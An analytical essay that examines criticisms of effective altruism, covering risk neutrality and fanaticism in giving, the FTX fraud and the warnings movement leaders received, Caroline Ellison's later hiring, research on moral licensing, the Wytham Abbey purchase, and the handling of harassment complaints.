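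Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a certain level. Constantin likes this idea because nobody can measure extremely small chances. But the rule is hard to apply consistently. The chance of dying in a crash on one short drive is well under one in a million, so a driver who ignored all such risks would never wear a seat belt.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more ordinary kind of caution, arguing that rational people may care about how outcomes are spread as well as about their average. Such a person values a gamble by taking its worst outcome and adding the possible gain, multiplied by a weight that can be smaller than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, one round of Cowen's game is worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 Earths, and the player should refuse unless the chance of winning is above 71%. Buchak also argues that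 it can be reasonable for cautious donors to divide their money among charities or to prefer a small, certain benefit. Her approach rules out Cowen's game but not fanaticism, because with the same squaring a one-in-1,000 chance gets a weight of one in a million, and a prize more than a million times larger than the certain good would still justify the gamble.

Wilkinson's argument gives little support to real donors who bet on remote possibilities. The donor in his example knows the probabilities, but a real donor has to guess them, and nobody can check whether a chance is 1 in 10^10 or 1 in 10^20. Guessing exposes the real donor to the optimiser's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value has been overestimated.

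Some effective altruists still think Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen was right in theory. They argue that people recoil from the bet because they cannot picture the prize. Doubling the value of the world would have to make up for everyone alive and for the future generations who might never exist, so a second Earth might not be nearly enough. It might take a world in which nobody aged and hardly anyone suffered. Opponents reply that creating new people does not make up for killing existing ones. But Cowen could have offered a million Earths instead of two, and at some point that reply becomes hard to defend. A better objection is that the bet would risk eight billion people's lives on one man's judgement, and almost all of them would refuse.

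### Other people's money

That objection applies to ordinary finance too. Suppose a founder has $1 billion to give away and holds $8 billion of his customers' money. He stakes all $9 billion on an even-money bet. If he wins, he has $18 billion, repays the customers and gives away $10 billion. If he loses, he gives away nothing and the customers lose $8 billion.

If the chance of winning is 51%, the founder expects to give away $5.1 billion instead of $1 billion, but he and his customers together gain only $0.18 billion on average. At 40%, he still expects to give away $4 billion, but together they lose $1.8 billion on average. Even then the bet appeals to him, because he keeps the winnings and his customers bear most of the losses.

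The case for risk neutrality in giving does not apply to Bankman-Fried. According to the forum post that quoted 80,000 Hours' summary, effective altruists developed it mainly for people managing their own savings, whose worst outcome is having nothing left to donate. The worldoptimization blog made the same assumption when it argued that "your downside is bounded at your entire net worth". 80,000 Hours did advise ambitious people to limit their risks, but the post notes that its examples concerned their own finances, health and careers, and did not mention customers or charities that were counting on their donations. Haghani and White call Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk a valid personal choice, but add that nothing they discuss justifies misusing clients' money.

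A risk-neutral utilitarian who calculated the expected value correctly would count the customers' losses. He might still decide that their dollars mattered less than dollars for malaria nets, but that would be an argument for theft, with all the problems of the accountant's argument. The customers deposited their money for safekeeping and never agreed to the bet, whatever its expected value.

Risk neutrality can also weaken a protection that customers usually have. Most founders become more careful as their company grows, because they have more to lose and would gain little from more money. A founder who values the tenth billion as much as the first lacks that reason for caution.

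## The FTX fraud as a test of the charge

Sam Bankman-Fried took about $8 billion from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, years after a leading effective altruist had persuaded him to get rich to help others. Scharpf thinks Bankman-Fried used effective altruism as an excuse, while Torres blames the movement for what he became. A criminal trial put much of the evidence on record, so readers can check both accusations.

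### From a lunch to a trading firm

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Torres dates their lunch to 2012, while TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, dates their meeting to 2013. TIME describes Bankman-Fried as already a utilitarian when they met. MacAskill convinced him to earn to give by working in finance.

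Bankman-Fried went to work for Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In the autumn of 2017 he started his own, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader and a donor to the movement, invested $6 million, and another donor, Jaan Tallinn, lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether. Naia Bouscal, an early software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that almost everyone who joined early on was an effective altruist and came for that reason.

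The firm was soon in trouble. Bouscal said it had no clear record of its trades or of how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried kept its own capital and its trading money in one pool. Executives believed he had agreed to own 40% of the firm, but he had registered himself as the sole owner. In April 2018 four of them confronted him with a document in which they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out, and he left the room without answering. The next day he refused to leave the firm, so all four resigned, along with roughly half of its 30 employees.

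### How the customers' money disappeared

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong, rebuilt Alameda with a few allies and started FTX in the spring of 2019. An exchange like FTX holds customers' money and coins while they trade, and is supposed to return them on request. Alameda traded on FTX on terms that no other customer had. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that the software let Alameda's balance fall below zero and gave it a credit line of $65 billion. Many customers also paid their deposits into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda could therefore spend their money without telling them.

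Prosecutors said that from 2019 this money paid for Alameda's trades, Bankman-Fried's investments, political donations and gifts to charity. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, lenders asked Alameda to repay its loans. It had put much of the money into investments that it could not sell quickly, so it used FTX customers' money to repay them. Caroline Ellison, who by then ran Alameda, drew up seven versions of its balance sheet, and Bankman-Fried chose which one to show lenders.

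FTX's grant fund, the Future Fund, opened the same year. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher from the movement, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. According to TIME, the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months.

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

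Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried a month later. Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, pleaded guilty and testified against him. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried has long said that FTX could have repaid its customers. The bankruptcy team did recover enough, partly by selling FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic, to pay most customers more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022. But the customers went without their money for years and missed a steep rise in cryptocurrency prices. At sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins, and who deserves no lighter sentence for his luck. The appeal judges agreed that the argument did not matter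 given the "robust" evidence of fraud, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

Appeals judges upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* that they also refused him a new trial. Bankman-Fried had applied to President Trump for a pardon that same week. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge* that the kind of clemency Bankman-Fried requested applies only after a prisoner has served the sentence. Bankman-Fried was still in prison in late November, according to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026).

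### Evidence that the ideas mattered

Ellison gave the most direct evidence. Weiss (2023), in *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, reports her saying that Bankman-Fried thought the only thing that mattered morally was maximising utility, and that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. She said his views slowly influenced hers, and that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders or take customers' money.

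A witness hoping for a lighter sentence has an obvious reason to blame her boss's philosophy for her own crimes. Ellison was sentenced to two years. But some of her own writing supports part of her account. In September 2026 the funding platform Manifund announced that it had hired her, and *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) linked to the blog worldoptimization as her Tumblr. This confirms that she wrote the blog's February 2021 post praising double-or-nothing bets, almost two years before she had any reason to please a prosecutor. The post supports what she said about the firm's attitude to risk, but it doesn't mention lying.

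What Bankman-Fried said before the collapse also fits the charge. The Ringer quotes him telling 80,000 Hours in April 2022 that "more good is *more good*" and that people should therefore be aggressive and try to hit home runs. Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew what he did was criminal and regretted only that he had made a very bad bet on the likelihood of getting caught. The imaginary accountant makes the same mistake when she misjudges how likely her theft is to be discovered.

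Still, Ellison described a general outlook. In Weiss's account, she did not describe Bankman-Fried weighing what customers would lose against what other people would gain, which would have been much stronger evidence. She also did not act like someone at peace with such a calculation. During the run on FTX, she wrote to him that she was in her best mood in about a year because the day she had long dreaded had finally come. Her dread is hard to explain if she really had come to believe that the rules did not apply, unless she was only afraid of being caught. She may have gone along with the fraud partly because her boss, whom she had dated on and off, told her to, and because stopping would have bankrupted the firm.

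### Evidence that they did not

A few days after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in messages whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. Futurism reports that he answered "Yeah", then added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". Many readers took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism.

Another reading is that Bankman-Fried's professed belief in moral limits was the front. *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the movement's forum, notes that Piper had just asked about earlier statements in which he agreed that there are strong moral limits on maximising the good. On this reading, he praised honesty in public while privately believing that a good enough cause could justify almost anything, rather as Henry Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might. His commitment to doing the most good would then have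 been sincere, though he did harm, and not a cover for fraud.

Two weeks later he told an interviewer that effective altruism was not the part that was "bullshit" and that he cared about it deeply, according to Axios' *Sam Bankman-Fried on what was real, what was "corporate bullshit"* (2022). The cryptocurrency critic Molly White warned against taking any of this at face value, arguing in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that everything he did after the collapse was meant to keep him out of jail. Her point applies better to the Axios interview than to the messages, which only hurt him. He said he had not meant them to be public. Piper replied that he knew she was a journalist and had answered an email in which she told him she was writing about the conversation. He may have been more candid in the messages than he intended, but he had been lying to customers for years, so his account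 of his own motives is unreliable.

Bankman-Fried's spending is better evidence, though it is mixed. The Future Fund's $160 million was about 2% of the $8 billion that customers were missing. FTX's property company spent more than $160 million on real estate in the Bahamas, where he and his closest colleagues shared a penthouse. FTX's new managers said the company had transferred $2.2 billion to him through various entities (CoinDesk, 2023), though much of this was for investments, not his own comfort. Prosecutors said he also spent more than $100 million of customers' money on political donations before the 2022 elections.

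Bankman-Fried may still have been sincere. Someone earning money to give away might invest first and donate later, and some of his political donations supported candidates who promised to prevent pandemics, one of the movement's causes. But the property is hard to explain as a way of doing the most good. The 2018 dispute over who owned Alameda also casts some doubt on his sincerity, because the people he outmanoeuvred wanted to give the profits to the same causes.

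Other people have committed very similar frauds without any such philosophy. Gerald Cotten, who ran the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, credited accounts under false names with money that did not exist, used it to trade against his own customers and lost. The Ontario Securities Commission found in 2020 that this trading caused most of his customers' losses, which came to at least C$169 million. Alex Mashinsky of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius got 12 years in prison for fraud in 2025. In *Why They Do It* (2016), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School concluded from interviews with dozens of convicted executives that few had carefully weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes. Bankman-Fried similarly told Piper that each step had seemed reasonable in isolation, and that he saw they were not reasonable only when he added them up.

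The colleagues who left in 2018 shared Bankman-Fried's beliefs, and they tried to remove him for dishonesty four years before the collapse. If the ideas alone made people ready to cheat, it is strange that half the firm left. But Ellison and Singh, who shared those beliefs, stayed. Leaving was also a different choice in 2018, when the stakes were much smaller and nobody there was yet covering a shortfall of billions of dollars.

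### Who had been warned

In 2018, Mac Aulay and others warned movement leaders including MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had broken a promise about ownership and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, according to TIME, which interviewed seven people and reviewed documents from the time. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. In emails among senior figures, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bouscal recalled that after one phone call with Mac Aulay, MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and seemed to threaten her. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond, so TIME's account comes mostly from the people who gave the warnings and others who heard about them.

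Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time. Senior members debated whether he should stay, and he left in 2019, but the Centre did not explain why. MacAskill still continued to support him in public. In 2022 he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked by text message whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

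Several facts count in the leaders' favour. The early employees told TIME that none of them had warned of a specific crime or foreseen a fraud of this size. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, written by one of them, points out that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after most of the warnings. Founders of new companies often fall out, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre. Professional investors, who could ask for FTX's accounts, valued the company at $32 billion in early 2022.

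The defence explains why the leaders did not suspect theft, but not why they kept recommending Bankman-Fried. The warnings were about lying, missing records and mixed-up money, and FTX failed in just those ways. A leader who could not tell which side was right could have kept quiet, or asked an outsider to look at the firm's books before accepting its money. Beckstead went to work for Bankman-Fried instead. About a fifth of the $160 million that the Future Fund gave away went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. TIME does not suggest that MacAskill took any of it for himself. One person who had worked closely with him said that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich, and called this "greed for access to a bunch of money,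 but with a philosopher twist".

The early employee who kept silent gave a more practical reason. Bankman-Fried had influence throughout the movement, and people who wanted jobs at its organisations did not want to cross him. Someone who did speak out remembered him boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over any accuser.

### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate in December 2022. In 2024 Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the organisation knew about the fraud. This answers the gravest suspicion, though it was never a very plausible one. The lawyers were working for one organisation, which published only a summary of their report, and their finding does not settle whether the movement's leaders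 handled the warnings of 2018 properly. Some members of the movement asked for a broader public inquiry, but none followed. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, held its own inquiry and found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money after the collapse.

Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards, and its projects began separating into independent organisations. These changes made it less likely that one failure would bring down all the projects, and reduced how often the same few people both gave and received grants.

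Members proposed more far-reaching changes. In *Doing EA Better*, a post from January 2023, an anonymous group argued that the movement depended too much on a few rich donors and that members should have more say in how the money was spent. The large funders did not hand over that power, and it is not obvious that they should have, since the money is theirs and members could also vote unwisely. A small task force studied reforms to boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblower protection, but it could only make recommendations. No body today can make the movement's organisations investigate a warning about a major donor.

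### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Manifund, which lets donors choose and fund charitable projects online, owes its approach partly to the Future Fund. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, invited Ellison to a festival in 2026 because he liked her writing, and they met there. She began a work trial at Manifund on 13 July and became a full-time employee on 10 August. For two months she published work and helped users under the name "Carol", until Chen revealed who she was on 11 September.

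Chen gave several reasons in the announcement. He believes in redemption, and Ellison had admitted her guilt, worked to repay creditors and served her prison sentence. He felt a debt to the Future Fund, which had given seed money to Manifund's sister project, Manifold. He also said that Manifund needs capable people because so much suffering remains in the world. Ellison, he said, had built a tool that found several transactions, worth five or six figures, that the database had recorded wrongly. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her.

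The reaction was hostile. Jacobin mentions "considerable uproar". One reader, Cate Hall, told Chen that he had shown terrible judgment and was likely to damage other organisations in the movement. Another reader observed that most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

Most people would agree that a fraudster who confessed, cooperated and served their sentence should be able to find a job. The stronger complaint is that some of Manifund's donors and users dealt with "Carol" without knowing that she had helped to misuse billions of dollars of customers' money. Many of them would have wanted to know this before trusting a platform that handles donations. Chen apologised for what he called a minor deception but said he still endorsed it, since people with famous names often work under pseudonyms. Ellison said she had wanted to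 avoid a public announcement before she knew whether she would keep the job. Both explanations are understandable, but both put the convenience of two insiders ahead of the people they were asking to trust them. Chen did publish Manifund's finances and source code, so outsiders can check its work, whereas FTX's customers could not check FTX's.

### Judging the three claims

The case moderately supports the claim that the ideas give sincere people reasons to do harm. Ellison provides more of that support than Bankman-Fried, because nobody can be sure what he believed. She testified that her own views had changed, and she appears to have cared about the cause before, during and after the fraud. His outlook probably made both of them more willing to gamble, and perhaps to lie. But the movement's published principles asked members to be honest, many believers at Alameda objected to dishonesty,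 and Cotten committed a similar theft without any philosophy behind it. The ideas may have helped to remove an obstacle to the fraud, but ambition, a rising market and unsupervised access to other people's money could have led to it without them.

The claim that the ideas serve as an excuse also has some support. FTX advertised itself with Bankman-Fried's photograph and the line "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good". His reputation for selflessness attracted staff, lenders and flattering publicity. He does not seem to have adopted these ideas to justify his fortune, though, because he took them up as a student, years before he was rich. His belief may have been sincere at first and become a convenient excuse later, but the record does not show whether or when that happened.

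The evidence is strongest on the concentration of influence within the movement. Donors from the movement provided Alameda's first capital, and most of its early staff were effective altruists. Former colleagues gave specific warnings about Bankman-Fried to a small circle of leaders who knew him well, and those leaders later accepted his money and praised him. Nobody outside the circle had the authority to make them investigate further. This would have been a serious failing even if he had turned out to be honest.

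One case cannot show how often any of this happens. Suppose that 5% of people who found large cryptocurrency exchanges steal from their customers, and that a belief in maximising either has no effect on that risk or doubles it to 10%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before hearing of FTX should afterwards give the doubling a probability of about 67%. That is a real change of mind but far from proof, and the fraud alone would justify no more. Critics also tend to pick FTX because it was a scandal, and a member who ran an honest company would not have attracted the same attention.

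The movement may have increased the risk of fraud in a simpler way, by advising idealistic graduates to seek the largest possible fortune. This advice sends them into industries where people can get rich quickly and supervision is weak, and where fraud is more common regardless of people's beliefs. Hardly anyone who earns to give follows Bankman-Fried's path, but his business was so large that one dishonest person was enough to harm a great many customers.

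## Whether a good cause excuses self-interest

Few effective altruists will control billions of dollars of other people's money, as Sam Bankman-Fried did, but many more have had to decide whether their work justifies a comfortable flight or a high salary, or whether a colleague is too useful to lose over a complaint. Critics think people who believe they are saving lives answer yes too easily.

The critics suspect that someone who claims to be doing an enormous amount of good can describe a personal benefit as a means to it and never have to defend that description to an outsider. Suppose a charity director flies overnight to a meeting. A business-class seat costs $3,000 extra and lets her work for six hours she would otherwise lose. If an hour of her work does $1,000 worth of good, the seat is worth buying. If it does $100 worth, she has spent $3,000 to do $600 worth of good, and the $2,400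 difference would have protected about 120 young children with malaria nets.

If a charity employee justifies a more expensive plane seat by the value of her time, even an honest estimate of that value will probably be too high, because nobody can observe what an hour of her work is worth and she wants the seat. Colleagues who fly on the same terms are poor judges of the estimate. A donor who read the expense claim could judge it better, but few donors see these claims. The seat may still be worth buying, because exhausted people work badly and charities have to compete for staff.

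### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have mostly studied utilitarian thinking through dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others, for example by pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. For *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave 208 students 14 of these dilemmas. Students more inclined to approve of the killing scored higher on scales of psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate people. But students may approve because they care about the people who would be saved or because they don't much mind killing someone.

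Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, built a questionnaire to measure two attitudes separately. They gave 77 statements to 960 people online and kept the nine that worked best. Five measure impartial beneficence, or caring equally about everyone's welfare, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if it could do others a great deal of good. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, or harming some people as a means to a greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb.

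People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy and to identify with all of humanity, while those who accepted instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and more psychopathic traits. In a second sample of 282 people, agreement with a plain statement of utilitarianism correlated at 0.37 with impartial beneficence and 0.16 with acceptance of instrumental harm. Among ordinary people, then, wanting to help everyone is largely separate from being willing to hurt someone.

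That is only partly reassuring about the movement. Of the 117 people who scored high on beneficence, 50 also scored high on harm. The two attitudes were also closely linked among moral philosophers, perhaps because philosophers try to make their views consistent. Effective altruists may resemble the philosophers more than the public, since about 70% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey leaned towards utilitarianism. Lucius Caviola, one of Kahane's co-authors, later studied members directly with two colleagues and found that people drawn to the movement are unusually willing to make sacrifices for distant strangers and unusually keen to help effectively. We can't infer from either trait how someone treats a junior colleague.

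Research on moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing something good, is more relevant to the critics' charge. In a typical experiment, some participants do or recall a good deed while others do a neutral task, and researchers compare how generously or honestly the two groups then behave. An early meta-analysis, which pooled many such studies, found that people behaved worse after a good deed by 0.31 standard deviations. That estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of a well-known licensing experiment, cites two estimates corrected for this, 0.18 and −0.05, the second of which is compatible with no effect.

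In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found that the conflicting results varied with whether anyone was watching. After they corrected for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when participants knew that others could see what they did and −0.01 when nobody was watching. An effect of 0.51 means that about 70% of the comparison group behaved better than the average person who had just done something good. Rotella and colleagues think that a good deed earns people a reputation, and that they can then behave slightly worse without losing it.

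This could apply to effective altruists, who often tell one another about their pledges and donations. But the experiments involve small acts in quick succession, and Rotella's team does not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. The team also compared existing experiments, which may have differed in ways other than whether anyone was watching.

Other researchers have tested whether people cheat more readily when someone else benefits. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven studies with 7,566 people in three countries. Participants who had committed themselves to another person cheated only 0.04 standard deviations more than other participants. Earlier meta-analyses had suggested a much larger effect, but one of them showed signs of publication bias. Swearing an oath to be honest reduced cheating.

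People may find it easier to excuse dishonesty that benefits a charity than dishonesty that benefits a partner. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026), pairs of students reported the results of dice rolls. When only the players gained, they reported about as many doubles as chance would produce. They were more dishonest when a charity also gained at no cost to them. The director's business-class seat is similar because both she and the cause gain. But this was a single experiment, mainly on biology and psychology students, and the money at stake was small.

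Thinking hard about ethics also doesn't seem to make people behave much better in general. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about things like voting, answering students' emails and giving to charity. Ethicists held stricter views on some of these but did not behave clearly better on any. For example, 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries had similar results, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

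Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. If he is right, a movement can raise its members' standards on matters where they expect a lot of one another, such as donations, without raising them on anything else.

### The manor house near Oxford

In April 2022 Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity, bought Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor house with 27 bedrooms. *Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for £15m* (Neate, 2024) gives the price as £14.9 million. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on Effective Ventures' board, proposed the project.

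The charity wanted a venue for workshops on important global problems, modelled on specialist conference centres such as Oberwolfach, a mathematicians' retreat in Germany, according to *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*. Effective Altruism for Christians reports that owning the house looked likely to be slightly cheaper than renting venues, though the calculation relied on assumptions that nobody could check in advance. Cotton-Barratt mainly argued that the house would make many more valuable workshops possible, which was even harder to check because it depended on how many would have happened elsewhere.

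One member of the movement made a rough calculation, assuming that owning a property costs about 5% of its value each year. For the Abbey, that would be about £745,000 a year, or £37,000 per event with 20 events a year. The same person guessed that 25 people could stay in Oxford for four nights for about $20,000 (£15,000). On those figures, the Abbey would have needed about 50 events a year to cost less than renting.

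*Reflections on Wytham Abbey* offers the best defence of this kind of spending. In early 2022 the movement had a great deal of money for each person working on catastrophic risks, and organising events took a lot of their time, so it made sense to spend money to save time. The same argument applies to flying business class. It may well be correct, but it depends on how highly people value their own time.

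The purchase of Wytham Abbey got little outside scrutiny beforehand. Many members first heard of it months later, through a critic's tweet. Cotton-Barratt said the organisers had not wanted to create hype and had planned to announce it when they were ready to take applications. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, did not object to the grant because he thought it wasn't his place to stop it. In a statement in the comments on Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, he called this a mistake. He wrote that FTX's huge promises had made money seem abundant and lowered his organisation's standards, and that he had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of "hypocrisy and self-servingness".

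Effective Ventures had agreed in advance to sell the Abbey if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its standards and asked for the sale. The employee who reviewed the project wrote that the Abbey would have comfortably passed the old standard, but that it now cost more to run than its events were worth. He ranked bad publicity among his ten most important considerations, but not in the top three.

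Another member suspected that the funders were protecting their image, and argued that selling the house at a large loss or leaving it empty made no sense for people trying to do the most good. Someone else replied that the public has good reason to distrust an organisation that spends heavily on what looks like a vanity project and will not share its calculations. This reply is persuasive, because outsiders could not tell a good purchase from an indulgent one, and a published calculation would have helped them.

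Effective Ventures sold the manor house in November 2025 for £6 million, about £8.9 million less than it had paid. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) puts the price slightly lower. The loss comes to nearly $12 million, enough to save almost 2,800 lives at GiveWell's estimate of $4,300 each. That comparison is a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy had set the money aside for global catastrophic risks and would not have spent it on malaria nets.

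Effective Ventures first said that the proceeds would go to high-impact charities. It later added that it would keep some for its own general costs, because it considered itself a high-impact charity. The grant had always allowed this, but a donor would want someone other than Effective Ventures to judge whether it was one.

Nobody in the movement owned the house, and the people who used it gained pleasant surroundings rather than money. The purchase looks more like a sincere misjudgement by people with too much money to spend than a scheme to enrich anyone.

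### Travel and pay when money was plentiful

Smaller benefits were more common. In late 2021 FTX offered effective altruists travel, housing and a $10,000 stipend if they came to the Bahamas to work alongside its staff for a few months. Student organisers could get funding for retreats and flights to conferences much more easily than a few years earlier. In April 2022 one organiser, George Rosenfeld, complained on the movement's forum about "free-spending EA". He thought it looked bad to outsiders and could distort members' judgement, since students who get free trips from a movement have a reason to believe its arguments.

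William MacAskill gave a similar warning the following month, but also argued that it would be wrong to leave so much money unspent. His own conduct does not fit the critics' account well. According to a 2022 profile in The New Yorker, he lived on about £26,000 a year and gave away the rest. But a frugal leader can still approve other people's expenses, and his example did not stop the spending Rosenfeld described.

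High pay is harder to judge than free travel. Suppose a programmer leaves a $300,000 job for a $120,000 job at a charity. She earns far more than most charity workers, but has given up $180,000 a year. A recent graduate with no better-paid option who takes the same job gives up nothing, and may earn more than any other employer would pay. Both can truthfully say that the charity needs to attract talented people. A board could tell them apart by asking what each would earn elsewhere, but its members may work at organisations that pay on the same scale.

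### Harassment and the people who heard about it

In February 2023, seven women connected to effective altruism described misconduct to TIME ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and corroborated the women's accounts with documents from the time and people they had told. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members often lived, worked and slept together. Several women said that men who controlled jobs or funding had pursued them. One of the accused men, who had helped run a shared house, denied two women's accusations against him.

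The women argued that the movement's goals gave men a "moral shield", letting them present themselves as altruists however they treated the people around them. The best evidence for this is the reasons people gave for not acting. One of the two women who accused the man at the shared house remembered that a mediator's conversations had focused on his important career. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes a March 2023 article about an overlapping community, in which a woman's friends dismissed accusations against male leaders as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

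Those friends reasoned as the critics would predict. But this evidence comes from recollections of a few conversations, and people in film, sport and universities have also protected talented men without any theory about the greater good.

One of the seven accounts concerned Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed buying Wytham Abbey. A woman said she had to stay at his home when she came to Britain for a job interview, and that he made a sexual remark to her there. In 2021 she reported this to Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was his friend. Wise spoke to him and he apologised, but he stayed on the board. Wise told the full boards shortly after the article appeared, and he resigned eight days later, according to Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*. Wise hoped she would eventually have told the board anyway,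 but admitted she might not have.

After hiring a law firm to investigate, Effective Ventures reported in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (January 2024) that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women. It said he had continued after Wise told him his behaviour was inappropriate, and in at least one case had kept contacting a woman after she asked him to stop. The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but said there were few checks on her decisions. They banned him from their activities for two years. He called his actions wrong and harmful and accepted the findings as broadly accurate, though he was confused by the one about continued contact.

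Wise's team had started sharing difficult cases among several people before 2023, and after the investigation she said the practice was much better established. The team was also working out how to get independent opinions on complaints about Effective Ventures' leaders. These reforms were sensible, but they did not help Frances, then an employee of the Centre itself. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), she describes what happened after someone unconnected with her work raped her. In November 2024 a colleague wrote a document that included a sexualised account of the rape and speculation about her mental health. He sent it to the chief executive and others, and at least 11 of the roughly 50 staff eventually had access to it.

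Frances learned of the document only because one recipient told her in secret, and for nine months the managers who had read it did nothing to protect her. Outside lawyers found that the document amounted to harassment, but the Centre still expected her to share an office with the person who wrote it, so she resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The author left, and the Centre hired an experienced personnel manager and settled with Frances without asking her to keep quiet. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive, apologised publicly and said the managers had concentrated on the author's complaints about someone else, which were the main subject of the document.

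No one in this account defended the author by saying that his work was too valuable to lose. The Centre argued instead that its staff valued candour with their managers, but the investigator did not accept this as a mitigating factor. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a good cause acts as a moral shield. It does show how badly an organisation can handle a complaint when the people responsible for acting on it failed to notice the problem.

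Nobody knows whether harassment is more common in the movement than elsewhere. Wise told TIME that she received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations. If they all came from the 6,000 people who attended the main conferences in 2022, and only one victim in 20 complained, about 7% of attendees were mistreated each year. If they came from the 58,000 people who used the Centre's programmes in 2025, and every victim complained, the figure was 0.03%. Both estimates rest on extreme assumptions, but the number of complaints alone isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

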